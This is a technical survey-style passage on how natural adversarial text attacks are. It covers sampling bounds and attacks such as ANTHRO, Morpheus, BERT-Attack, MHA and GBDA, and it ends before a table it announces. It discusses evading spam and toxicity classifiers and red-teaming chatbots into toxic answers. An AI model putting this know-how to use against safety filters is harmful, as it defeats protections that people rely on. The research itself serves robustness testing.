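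AI safety research has a similar bound. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers", software agents that choose at random from the best-scoring part of a distribution of ordinary actions. Taylor proved that choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of choosing from the whole distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. An attack with a 5% success rate chooses from the "top" 5%, so it can multiply the share of unnatural text by at most 20.

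Some attacks draw a fixed number of texts, $n$, and keep the one that fools the victim most convincingly. The output can be unnatural only if at least one of the $n$ draws was, so

$$P(\text{output is unnatural}) \le n \cdot p(A)$$

With 0.1% unnatural text and 100 draws, up to 10% of the selected texts can be unnatural (9.5% if calculated exactly). The same limit follows from a formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). If $F(x)$ is the probability that a draw scores no higher than $x$, and $F^-(x)$ the probability that it scores lower, then the best of $n$ draws is $x$ with probability $F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n$, assuming no ties. This is never more than $n$ times $p(x)$, the probability of getting $x$ in a single draw. With 100 draws, a rare text with the highest score becomes nearly 100 times as likely, a rare text at the 99th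 percentile becomes about 37 times as likely, and a text in the middle of the ranking is almost never selected. The worst case therefore occurs only if the unnatural texts are the ones that fool the victim best.

A designer who wants to rely on these bounds needs a source that rarely produces unnatural text. If 5% of draws succeed, $p(A)$ has to be below 0.25% for them to guarantee that less than 5% of the output is unnatural. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,200 raw draws with no unnatural text among them. Judging the selected texts directly is much easier, because about 60 with none unnatural support the same 5% limit.

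### Natural to which observers?

Selected texts can't be statistically identical to the source. The usual measure of the difference is total variation, which *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event $E$:

$$TV(P, Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same text. Between the selected texts and $p$ it is exactly $1 - p(S)$. To see why, take "the text fools the victim" as the event. It is certain for a selected text and has probability $p(S)$ for an ordinary draw. No other event does better, because

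$$p(E \mid S) - p(E) \le p(E \cap S)\left(\frac{1}{p(S)} - 1\right) \le 1 - p(S)$$

At a 5% success rate, the total variation is 0.95. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies Le Cam's lemma to machine-written text. By this lemma, an observer's false alarm rate and miss rate must add up to at least 1 minus the total variation, which here is 5%. An observer who knows the right label and can run the victim reaches this limit by flagging every text the victim gets wrong, which catches all the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary draws.

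So the attack texts cannot have the same distribution as natural text unless the victim always errs. But the person reading a phishing email cannot run the spam filter, and probably couldn't guess which emails fool it. A guarantee can still hold for that reader, provided that it specifies which observers it covers. Each observer has their own set $A$ of texts they would flag, and the bound applies to each set separately.

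The choice of observer makes an enormous difference when the source is a language model.

- **Ordinary readers.** Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news items from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between their ratings of human and machine text. The generators were older models such as GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. About 98% of the items were machine-written, so probably only around 50 judgements concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest difference.
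- **Experienced readers.** Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, took the majority vote of five people who often write with language models. It was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, even though some of the machine text had been through paraphrasing or "humanizing".
- **Other language models.** Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. On a smaller sample, it recognised only 79% of texts in which a model had written up or edited a person's ideas. The documents averaged about 750 words, so one-sentence reviews may be harder.

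An attack that samples whole texts from a language model may therefore go unnoticed by a casual reader but have no chance of getting past a platform that screens posts with a current model.

Detectability also depends on how many texts the observer sees. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that the probability of a detector scoring a random machine text above a random human one is at most $\frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$. At a total variation of 0.1 this is about 60%, little better than guessing. However, Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation between a collection of machine texts and a collection of human texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent texts from one source grows. For example, a mail provider may see thousands of emails from a phishing campaign even if each recipient sees only one.

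### Putting a price on leaving the source

Instead of demanding success, an attacker can reward it. The attack distribution is then

$$q_b(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, e^{r(x)/b}$$

where $r(x)$ is higher for texts that fool the victim, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $b$ sets the price of leaving $p$. With a very large $b$ the attack just samples from $p$, and with a small one it chases the reward.

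Korbak and colleagues show that this distribution maximizes the average reward minus $b$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ over texts drawn from the attack distribution $q$. Without the penalty, the attack would maximize its average reward by outputting only the highest-scoring text or texts.

For a reward of 1 for fooling the victim and 0 otherwise, the earlier example (2% unnatural, 5% successful) gives these figures.

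| Price $b$ | Texts that fool the victim (%) | Unnatural texts, at worst (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 28.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.25 | 74.2 | 29.7 |
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 40.0 |

A higher penalty makes the texts look more natural only because it mixes in more that fail. Among the texts that succeed, the worst case is 40% in every row, because a yes-or-no reward raises the probability of all of them by the same factor. An attacker who discards the failures therefore gets the same distribution of texts as rejection sampling would give.

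The weight $b$ on naturalness affects which successful texts are favoured when the reward is graded, for example by the victim's confidence in the wrong label. A low weight then favours texts that fool the victim by a wide margin, whether or not they are natural. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses a graded reward in its Metropolis-Hastings attack, which aims to sample texts in proportion to a language model's probability times the victim's probability for a wrong label. This is the formula above with $r$ as the logarithm of the victim's probability and $b = 1$.

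Choosing how much weight to give naturalness is hard in practice. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write prompts that make a chatbot give toxic answers, weighting toxicity and the prompt's probability under a reference model separately. They warn that too much weight on toxicity would likely produce improbable prompts that exploit quirks of the toxicity classifier, and that too much weight on probability would produce prompts that don't elicit toxic answers. Probability was also a poor measure of naturalness. Two grammatical prompts had a much lower overall reward than a shorter, plainer one, although all three scored high on toxicity.

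A small KL divergence is weak evidence of naturalness. Keeping only the 5% of draws that fool the victim gives a divergence of $\log 20$, or about 3.0, yet 40% of the output could still be unnatural. For the best of 100 draws, Beirami and colleagues' upper limit on the divergence is about 3.6.

These guarantees also apply only to attacks that sample. An attack might instead search for the single text with the highest combined score for reward and probability. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains that such a search can settle on one fixed choice, with no limit on how bad that choice is. If that text is unnatural, the attack produces unnatural output every time, however small $p(A)$ is.

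### Three gaps in any guarantee

Three problems remain even when an attack samples correctly from its source. The source is only a model of human text, selection favours samples that reflect the model's flaws, and correct sampling does not guarantee that the attack is valid.

Language models produce some unnatural text because of their training. Training heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears, so the model learns to give every word a little. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) therefore treats a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of words and a nearly uniform one. Even if only one word in a thousand comes from the nearly uniform distribution, about 18% of 200-word emails contain at least one such word.

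A common remedy is truncation, which bans improbable words at each step. Under Hewitt and colleagues' assumptions, the right cutoff would remove every word that the true distribution excludes, but nobody knows the quantities needed to set it exactly. Truncation also removes good words. After "Donald", for example, one popular method allowed GPT-2 only "Trump". An attacker may therefore lose some unusual but natural texts on which the victim would have erred.

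In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) directly measured the mismatch between a model's probabilities and those of the language it was trained on. They treated the output of one GPT-2 model as a complete language, so they knew the true probability of every sentence, and trained other models on samples from it. The new models gave genuine sentences too little probability, especially rare ones, and gave garbled sentences too much. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not remove it. Current models are far better, but Desai and colleagues' results show that their writing is still easy to tell from a person's. A collection of real human texts avoids this gap if it matches the setting of the attack.

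Keeping only the successful draws can magnify any mismatch between the source and human writing. If the source's total variation distance from human writing is 0.01 and 5% of draws succeed, the mismatch alone can add as much as 20 percentage points to the share of output that is unnatural.

**Selection.** In the worst case, the attacks that succeed are also the unnatural ones, and this sometimes happens in practice. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to write prompts that draw toxic answers from a chatbot. It reports that the toxicity classifier gives gibberish arbitrary scores of about 0.2 to 0.3, which are high enough that the attacking model can get stuck producing it. Because the flaw is in the classifier that judges success, some prompts counted as successful have not really attacked the chatbot.

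The usual penalty for diverging from the reference model should discourage gibberish, but Kwon and colleagues argue that in their type of training it distorts the target distribution. They replaced it with a rule that gives a prompt no reward if its least likely words are too improbable under the reference model. This rule adds a naturalness filter back into the attack, and a search can exploit this one too.

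A natural text can still be invalid, because the attack may have changed the correct answer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the victim model had to decide whether a sentence follows from the statement that a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth. The attack changed "a male has a device near his mouth", which follows, to "a man has a device near his car", which is natural but doesn't follow.

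An attack keeps only the rewrites for which the victim's prediction differs from the original label, so rewrites whose true label has changed are a larger share of its successes than of all its rewrites. That share grows as the victim improves. Suppose a rewriter reverses the sentiment of 3% of reviews and the victim misclassifies 5% of texts. Out of 10,000 rewrites, the attack counts 485 real errors and 285 correct predictions on reversed reviews as successes, so 37% of its successes are invalid. If the victim misclassifies only 1% of texts, the invalid share rises to 75%.

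## Limiting edits to changes that people make or language models predict

The bounds above apply to attacks that draw whole texts from a source. Other attacks edit the original text, but allow only changes that people make or that a language model predicts at that point. This restriction can guarantee something about each edit, but it doesn't directly guarantee anything about a text with several edits.

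### Misspellings collected from real writing

Human errors are an obvious place to start because, as Roth and colleagues put it, they disguise an adversarial text as a badly written one. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, built tables of words and their known misspellings. The French errors came from Wikipedia edit histories, the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers, and the German ones from both kinds of source. They then replaced every word in a set of TED talks that had an error in the tables, picking one at random if there were several.

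One French-to-English system's BLEU score, which rates translation quality out of 100 by overlap with a human translation, fell from 42.5 to 17.4. Google Translate's score fell from 43.3 to 16.7, and running Google's spell-checker on the input first raised it only to 21.4.

The choice of errors did not depend on the victim model, so it could not favour strange ones. The errors were also of kinds that simple typo generators miss. In a sample of about 40 German errors, 34% followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out a letter. But the tables had errors for 41% of the words in the French test set and 51% in the Czech one. Each misspelling came from a real writer, but few people misspell half their words, and the errors in a single sentence came from different people. A designer who wants believable text should also copy the rate at which people make errors,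 although this weakens the attack.

Inserted errors may also represent naturally messy text poorly. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), training on artificial typos recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the score lost to inserted natural errors. The same training did not significantly change the score on MTNT, a test set of naturally noisy comments.

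People misspell some words deliberately. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 variant spellings, such as "democRATs", "dirrrty" and "de-pres-sion", from 18 million sentences, many of which were hateful or otherwise sensitive. Their attack, ANTHRO, looks for replacements that sound like the original word.

1. It gives each word a code by keeping the first two letters, dropping later vowels and turning the remaining consonants into digits. Look-alikes such as "0" and "o" count as the same letter. "Democrats" and "demokRATs" both become DE5263.
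2. It retrieves every collected spelling that has the same code and differs by at most one character.
3. It tries these spellings in the most influential words first, until the label flips.

Against a BERT classifier, ANTHRO succeeded on 71% to 82% of abusive comments, and on 60% to 65% when a spelling corrector and other clean-up tools processed the text first. However, ANTHRO doesn't check whether a replacement keeps the meaning. As described, it would offer "shop" for "ship", since both have the code SH100. A deliberate spelling can also express an attitude, so changing "democrats" to "democRATs" would make a neutral comment hostile.

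Le and colleagues checked how many of the spellings appear elsewhere. For five common swear words, at least 50 Reddit users had written 82% of ANTHRO's variants, compared with 52% of those from TextBugger, an attack that makes up typos by rule. For a longer list of offensive words, 56% of ANTHRO's variants and 7% of TextBugger's appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. ANTHRO's spellings are closer to real usage, but almost half of those for the longer list did not appear in the news comments.

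Judges also compared ANTHRO's and TextBugger's versions of the same comment and rated which was more likely to be written by a human. ANTHRO averaged about 0.7, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Some judges said they had seen spellings like ANTHRO's on Reddit or YouTube, and people who don't visit such sites may be less accepting of them. The comparison did not include unedited comments, so it doesn't show how often ANTHRO's output would arouse suspicion.

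### Wrong word endings and rewrite rules

Language learners often choose the wrong form of a word. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) bases an attack called Morpheus on this kind of error. For each noun, verb and adjective in a text, Morpheus tries the word's other inflected forms (usually fewer than five) and keeps the one that most increases the target model's loss. It changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and a question-answering model that had correctly answered "2018" then found no answer.

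For each of 260 altered texts that had caused large failures, three crowd workers judged whether a native speaker, an experienced second-language speaker, a beginner or no human could have written it. The results for the altered questions depended on who was judging.

| Who could have written it? | Native US English speakers (%) | Unrestricted workers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A native speaker | 11.6 | 22.8 |
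| A second-language speaker | 42.8 | 53.6 |
| A beginner | 31.8 | 17.2 |
| No human | 13.8 | 6.4 |

Morpheus produces text that most readers accept as human if they have reason to expect a language learner. The same errors would make readers suspicious of an email that claims to come from a bank. Nearly half of the implausible texts contained a change from "is" or "are" to "am" or "been", which a designer could forbid.

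Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus finds the errors that hurt the victim model rather than the errors that learners tend to make. Random inflections lowered one model's score on answerable questions from 88.5 to 84.9, while Morpheus lowered it to 69.5, so most of the drop came from choosing inflections that hurt the model. The chosen inflections also had a different distribution from those in ordinary questions. Sampling errors at the rates found in second-language speakers' writing, which Tan and colleagues propose as future work, would better show how well a product works for those speakers.

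Rewrite rules change text without introducing errors. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, paraphrased sentences by translating them into Portuguese and French and back, kept the paraphrases that changed the victim model's prediction, and generalised them into simple replacement rules. Changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2% of the correct predictions of a model that answers questions about pictures, and changing "What" to "Which" before a noun flipped 3.9%. In film reviews, changing "movie" to "film" flipped 2% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions.

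Such rules usually make one small change per sentence, and a person can approve a rule once for use on thousands of texts. That approval is still necessary, because experts accepted an average of 17.3 of 20 proposed rules for sentiment but only 8.7 of 20 for questions about pictures. They judged whether the rules preserved meaning, not whether the results sounded natural, so an accepted rule can still produce a slightly odd question such as "Which kind of floor is it?"

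Besides approving the rule, someone should read a sample of the texts whose predictions it flips. Ribeiro and colleagues required a rule to preserve meaning in at least 90% of cases, but a typical rule flips only 1% to 4% of predictions, so every flip could come from the cases where the meaning changes.

### Words that a language model predicts

BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes the following steps.

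1. Like TextFooler, the attack ranks words by how far the victim's confidence falls without them. Only a set percentage of the words, those with the largest falls, are eligible for replacement.
2. It gives BERT the complete text once, with nothing blanked out, and reads off the $K$ most likely words at every position. Leaving the original word visible keeps the suggestions close to it. If "cat" were missing from "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well.
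3. It drops very common words such as "the" and, for sentiment tasks, any antonyms on a list. For rare words, which BERT stores in pieces, it combines the predicted pieces and ranks the combinations by perplexity.
4. It tries the remaining candidates one word at a time, much as TextFooler does, until the label flips.

Li and colleagues thought this could replace a fluency filter because BERT has already taken the context into account. Alzantot's attack runs its language-model filter on every attempt, while BERT-Attack needs only one pass. BERT-Attack took 16 seconds per film review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for Alzantot's attack.

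The argument is reasonable for a single word from the top of BERT's list. But the attack considers all $K$ candidates, however improbable, and chooses among them by their effect on the victim model. In one of the paper's examples, "i highly recommend it" became "i inordinately recommend it". Requiring a minimum probability would remove some of these words and weaken the attack only slightly. When Li and colleagues tried this, the victim's accuracy under attack rose only from 11.4% to 12.4%.

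Another problem with the single pass is that BERT bases every suggestion on the original text, so its suggestions don't account for earlier replacements. If a review contains "he tells a joke", BERT might suggest "cracks" for "tells" and "story" for "joke". Each replacement works alone, but together they produce "he cracks a story".

In Li and colleagues' own study, three annotators rated the grammar of altered film reviews nearly as high as that of the originals (3.7 versus 3.9 out of 5). In the later survey of 378 readers, however, participants suspected 64% of BERT-Attack's texts, slightly more than they suspected of TextFooler's. These results are compatible because the survey measured suspicion rather than grammar and used shorter texts. None of its texts was longer than 50 words, while the film reviews came from a collection with an average length of about 215 words, in which the attack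 changed about 4% of the words. Li and colleagues expected contextual replacement to work less well on very short texts.

Even their own study gave weaker support to their claim about meaning. For pairs of sentences, annotators gave the expected label to 90% of the originals but only 70% of the altered versions. They concede that BERT's suggestions are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

Two similar attacks appeared the same year. *BAE* (2020), by Garg and Ramakrishnan, uses BERT to insert words as well as replace them. CLARE, the attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), can also merge two neighbouring words into one. It hides the original word from the model, so it needs other ways to stay close to the original text. According to *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which reuses CLARE's settings, a candidate needs a similarity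 score of at least 0.7 and a probability of at least 0.005, so a word with only a 1 in 200 chance under the model can pass. CLARE also chooses the edit for each position separately before combining them, so its edits can clash, as BERT-Attack's can.

### Why acceptable edits do not add up to an acceptable text

Even without clashes, small risks accumulate. If each edit is acceptable with probability $a$, independently of the others, then the probability that all $m$ edits are acceptable is

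$$P(\text{all acceptable}) = a^m$$

With $a = 0.95$, the chance that all edits are acceptable is about 60% for ten edits and 36% for twenty. For a 95% chance that all ten are acceptable, each would need a 99.5% chance of being acceptable. Ten edits is realistic, since BERT-Attack changed an average of 4.4% of the words in film reviews, which is nine or ten words in a 215-word review.

The way an attack selects edits makes this worse. Suppose 5% of the candidates are unacceptable, but the attack is three times as likely to choose an unacceptable candidate as an acceptable one, because odd words change the victim model's output more. The share of unacceptable edits rises from 5% to about 14%, and the chance that all ten edits are acceptable falls to 23%.

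Real edits depend on one another. With misspellings, this can help the attacker, because one typo makes the next more believable. Le and colleagues tested a version of ANTHRO that could also use TextBugger's made-up typos, and judges found its output about as human-like as that of ANTHRO alone. They suggest that a few convincing misspellings are enough to make a whole sentence seem human. In carefully edited prose, however, each odd word is more likely to draw attention to the others.

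An attacker can also reduce $m$. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) tracked a greedy synonym attack on four film reviews. As the attack pushed the victim further towards the wrong answer, the number of replaced words rose quickly and similarity to the original fell. Their attack, HydraText, therefore searches for edits that fool the victim, replace few words and keep the text similar to the original. They report that people found its output harder to tell from human writing than the output of competing attacks.

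### People making the replacements themselves

People might choose less clumsy words than algorithms do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to attack a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. After three practice tasks, each worker received four film reviews. They could replace individual words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After every change they saw the classifier's new prediction, and colours showed which words most influenced it. They had to submit at least 15 versions of a review before moving on to the next.

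This produced 170 usable attempts. The researchers ran four algorithms on the same reviews, and other people then rated sentiment and naturalness on five-point scales. The figures for naturalness and queries cover only successful texts that kept their sentiment.

| Attacker | Label flipped (%) | Sentiment kept when flipped (%) | Loss of naturalness (points) | Queries per success | Texts with added grammar errors (%) |
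|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 0.50 | 10.9 | 34.7 |
| GeneticAttack, faster version | 38.2 | 86 | −0.16 | 3,558 | 37.1 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 0.67 | 515 | 56.5 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 0.20 | 293 | 92.4 |
| PSO | 100.0 | 82 | 0.17 | 140,956 | 22.4 |

Among these texts, the human versions did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any algorithm. People did significantly better than BAE only on failed attempts. Fewer than 50 human-made texts both flipped the label and kept their sentiment, so the margins of error still allow a moderate difference between people and algorithms in either direction.

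More surprisingly, people were much worse at preserving sentiment, despite instructions to preserve it. The coloured highlights may have steered them towards the words that expressed the opinion. In one review, a worker replaced "dullest" with "simplest", although raters still found the review clearly negative.

The workers' most striking advantage was that they needed only about 11 queries per success, but this figure leaves out the queries used to colour the words by importance. Measuring importance takes about one query per word, so a 200-word review would add around 200 queries and most of the advantage over BAE would disappear. The algorithms' figures should already include such queries. The workers still needed to try far fewer replacements, probably because they could rule out most bad words without querying the classifier.

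BAE's grammar errors may arise because BERT's vocabulary contains word pieces as well as whole words. For example, where the worker wrote "simplest", BAE wrote "the liest movies", and "liest" looks like the end of a word such as "loveliest". An easy fix would be to stop BERT from proposing word pieces.

### Is replacing single words the real limit?

Mozes and colleagues suggest that word-level attacks may be too restrictive even for people, and that researchers should turn to phrases. In one example that supports this, a worker changed the opening of a review from "it boggles the mind" to "it amazes the mind". "Amazes" is a good synonym, but the idiom requires "boggles", and someone free to rephrase would have written "it amazes me". A word-swap attack cannot adjust the surrounding words when a replacement doesn't quite fit.

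The success rates support the same conclusion, though less clearly. When the workers replaced words without having to preserve meaning or grammar, they flipped the label 86% of the time, compared with 49% under the full rules. When they wrote adversarial reviews from scratch, they succeeded 80% of the time. This is not a fair test of rephrasing, because a writer with no source text can choose an easy subject and doesn't have to preserve anyone else's meaning.

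Ribeiro and colleagues gave workers ten attempts to rewrite a sentence in any way that kept its meaning. The workers found a valid adversarial text in 34% of trials for questions about pictures and 25% for sentiment, while an automatic paraphraser succeeded in 36% and 26%. When workers instead chose from the paraphraser's five best suggestions, the rates rose to 45% and 33%. For a small test set, the best use of people may therefore be to have them choose among a model's suggestions rather than write their own.

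Word replacement can also work quite well when suitable replacements are easy to find. In the table above, PSO's successful texts lost only 0.17 points of naturalness. These were long, informal reviews, and Mozes and colleagues expect suitable replacements to be harder to find in journalism or academic prose.

Recent word-level attacks are not necessarily more natural than earlier ones. GAversary, the 2026 attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, uses an evolutionary search to combine word replacements, and chooses new words using up to four words of context on either side. On short film reviews, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5%. But GAversary changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE, and it doesn't require replacements to keep the original part of speech or the edited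 text to stay similar overall to the original.

Some of GAversary's output is plainly unnatural, such as "crying cascade over per screen effortlessly". According to its description, the method does not change words like "the", but it repeatedly replaced "the" with "per". The researchers did not test the texts on readers, and they recommend the attack for cases where finding weaknesses matters more than producing realistic text.

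The changes reported for SCALA, the 2025 attack mentioned earlier, each replace a single word, so problems can't build up over several edits and replacements can't clash with each other. But the attack still selects that word for its effect on the model, so someone has to read the successful replacements.

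## Searching under a language model's probability

When an attack checks each edit only against the original text, two edits that are acceptable on their own can still clash. A search can catch such clashes by scoring the whole text with a language model after every change. The attacks below guide their search by combining that score with a measure of how close the victim model is to an error.

### The Metropolis-Hastings attack

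Zhang and colleagues based their attack, MHA, on Metropolis-Hastings sampling. This is a standard way to draw from a distribution when one can compare the probabilities of two texts but cannot add up the probabilities of all possible texts. The sampler moves at random from text to text and accepts or rejects each move, so that in the long run it visits every text in proportion to its probability. MHA's target is

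$$\pi(x) \propto LM(x) \cdot C(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

where $LM(x)$ is a language model's probability for the whole text and $C(\tilde{y} \mid x)$ is the victim's probability for a wrong label $\tilde{y}$. It is a reward-weighted distribution of the kind described earlier. With black-box access to confidence scores, the attack starts from the original text and repeats these steps.

1. It moves to the next word, going back to the first word after the last, and chooses at random whether to replace, insert or delete.
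2. For a replacement, one language model reading forwards and another reading backwards shortlist the 30 words that best fit the gap. The attack queries the victim with each and draws one in proportion to $\pi$. For an insertion, it adds a random word and then replaces that word in the same way. A deletion just removes the word.
3. It accepts the new text $x'$ with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1, \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,g(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

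Here $g(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Including it corrects for moves that are more likely in one direction than the other. If the attack rejects $x'$, it keeps $x$.

4. It stops when the victim's label changes, or after 200 proposals.

A second version uses white-box access to build a different shortlist. It multiplies each word's language-model score by the cosine similarity between the victim's gradient and the change in embedding that the word would cause. This moves words that push the victim towards the wrong label up the list. It only replaces words, because the gradient for an insertion or deletion is hard to compute.

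### How much probability the attack gives up

Suppose a rewrite lowers a sentence's probability from $10^{-20}$ to $4 \times 10^{-22}$ and raises the victim's probability for the wrong label from 0.02 to 0.9. If the attack is as likely to propose this change as to propose its reversal, the two $g$ terms cancel, and the ratio is

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{-22} \times 0.9}{10^{-20} \times 0.02} = 1.8$$

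The attack always accepts a proposed sentence when the ratio is above 1, so it accepts one that is 25 times less probable than the sentence it replaces. The target penalizes unnatural sentences but sets no minimum for naturalness.

How much sentence probability the attack will give up depends on the victim model. If the victim initially gives the wrong label a probability of 0.02, that probability can rise at most 50-fold. If a more confident victim starts at 0.0001, it can rise up to 10,000-fold, so the attack will accept far less probable sentences.

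Length matters too. Since $LM(x)$ is not averaged over the words, removing a word usually raises it, which tilts the target towards shorter texts.

MHA's actual proposals are not symmetric, and for replacements it makes the trade at the proposal step, before the acceptance test. When it draws from the shortlist, the new sentence in the example is 1.8 times as likely to be drawn as the old one. If the old word is also on the black-box version's shortlist, the $g$ terms bring the acceptance ratio to exactly 1.

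In theory, Metropolis-Hastings samples approach the distribution $\pi$ over many steps, but MHA stops at the first label change. It therefore returns the first successful text on a short random walk from the original, rather than a draw from $\pi$. Zhang and colleagues note that stopping this early can leave a sentence incomplete.

### Lower perplexity, but not clearly better text

Zhang and colleagues attacked two small pre-BERT neural networks. One classified IMDB film reviews, and the other judged whether one sentence in a pair from SNLI follows from the other. They compared MHA with GeneticAttack, which uses a language model only as a filter, and measured perplexity with GPT-2. Three volunteers ranked SNLI outputs from most fluent (1) to least fluent (3).

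| Dataset | Attack | Success (%) | Queries | Perplexity | Mean fluency rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | GeneticAttack | 98.7 | 1,428 | 421 | not ranked |
| IMDB | MHA, black-box | 98.7 | 1,372 | 386 | not ranked |
| IMDB | MHA, gradient-guided | 99.9 | 748 | 375 | not ranked |
| SNLI | GeneticAttack | 76.8 | 972 | 834 | 1.93 |
| SNLI | MHA, black-box | 86.6 | 682 | 359 | 1.80 |
| SNLI | MHA, gradient-guided | 88.6 | 525 | 332 | 2.03 |

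The gradient-guided version had the lowest perplexity but the worst human rank. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gradient brings in words that people find less fluent. The volunteers ranked only 20 examples, so the differences in rank could easily be chance. Even so, they did not rank the gradient-guided texts as more fluent than GeneticAttack's, although the perplexity was 60% lower.

Validity depended on the task. For the film reviews, MHA could not change negations or sentiment words, and volunteers confirmed the original label for 99.2% of the black-box outputs and 96.7% of the gradient-guided ones. MHA had no such restriction on SNLI. In the microphone example, the black-box attack replaced "mouth" with "car", and the gradient-guided attack used "home". Both sentences are fluent, but the correct answer for both is "neutral". The victim model gave that answer, and both attacks counted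 it as an error. GeneticAttack's output, "a masculine has a device near his mouth", kept the meaning but was not fluent.

The other SNLI example in the paper has a similar problem. The statement describes men on a beach with refuse carts, and the sentence to judge is "empty trash cans are sitting on a beach". Gradient-guided MHA changed "empty" to "the", and the victim switched from "contradiction" to "entailment", which is arguably the right label for the new sentence. Nothing in MHA's target connects the new text to the old one, so any fluent sentence with a different correct label is a good candidate. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the embedding distance between a replacement and the original word.

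### Optimising a distribution over words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, added such a link to the original text. Their attack, GBDA, adjusts a distribution of texts rather than a single text, so it can use gradients even though words are discrete.

GBDA keeps a table $\Theta$ with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns each row into probabilities. At the start, most of the probability is on the original tokens. The attack then repeats the following procedure 100 times.

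1. It draws random noise from a Gumbel distribution for every entry in the table. It then adds the noise $g_i$ to each row $\Theta_i$ and turns the result into weights for the tokens at position $i$:

$$\text{weights}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{g_i + \Theta_i}{T}\right)$$

This is the Gumbel-softmax. At a temperature $T$ close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on one token, as in an ordinary random draw. At higher temperatures, the result is a blend of tokens, such as 70% "perfect" and 30% "spotless".

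2. It gives the models the corresponding blend of embeddings. Because a blend can change smoothly, the attack can compute how each entry in $\Theta$ affects the loss.
3. It adjusts $\Theta$ to reduce the loss.

Afterwards, it draws real tokens from the final distribution and stops at the first text that fools the victim, or after 100 texts. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{margin}} + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1 - R_{\text{BERT}})\right]$$

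The margin loss $\ell_{\text{margin}}$ falls to zero once the wrong label leads by a chosen amount. NLL is the negative logarithm of the text's probability under a language model, so it penalises text that isn't fluent. $R_{\text{BERT}}$ is BERTScore, which compares the new text with the original. Guo and colleagues set the fluency weight $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ to 1 and chose similarity weights $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 20 and 200.

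GBDA could sacrifice fluency for a stronger attack, much as MHA does. With a two-label victim, the rewrite in the earlier example would raise the fluency penalty by $\ln 25$, or 3.2, and lower the margin loss by about 6.1. The total loss would fall unless the similarity penalty rose by more than 2.9. A fall of 0.05 in BERTScore adds 1 to the similarity penalty at the lowest similarity weight and 10 at the highest, so the same rewrite could lower the total loss under one setting and raise it under another.

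The next table gives a BERT classifier's accuracy after each attack, with the cosine similarity between the original and altered texts in brackets. In the transfer attack, GBDA optimised its distribution against a GPT-2 classifier, then tried up to 1,000 draws from it on BERT, using only BERT's predicted labels.

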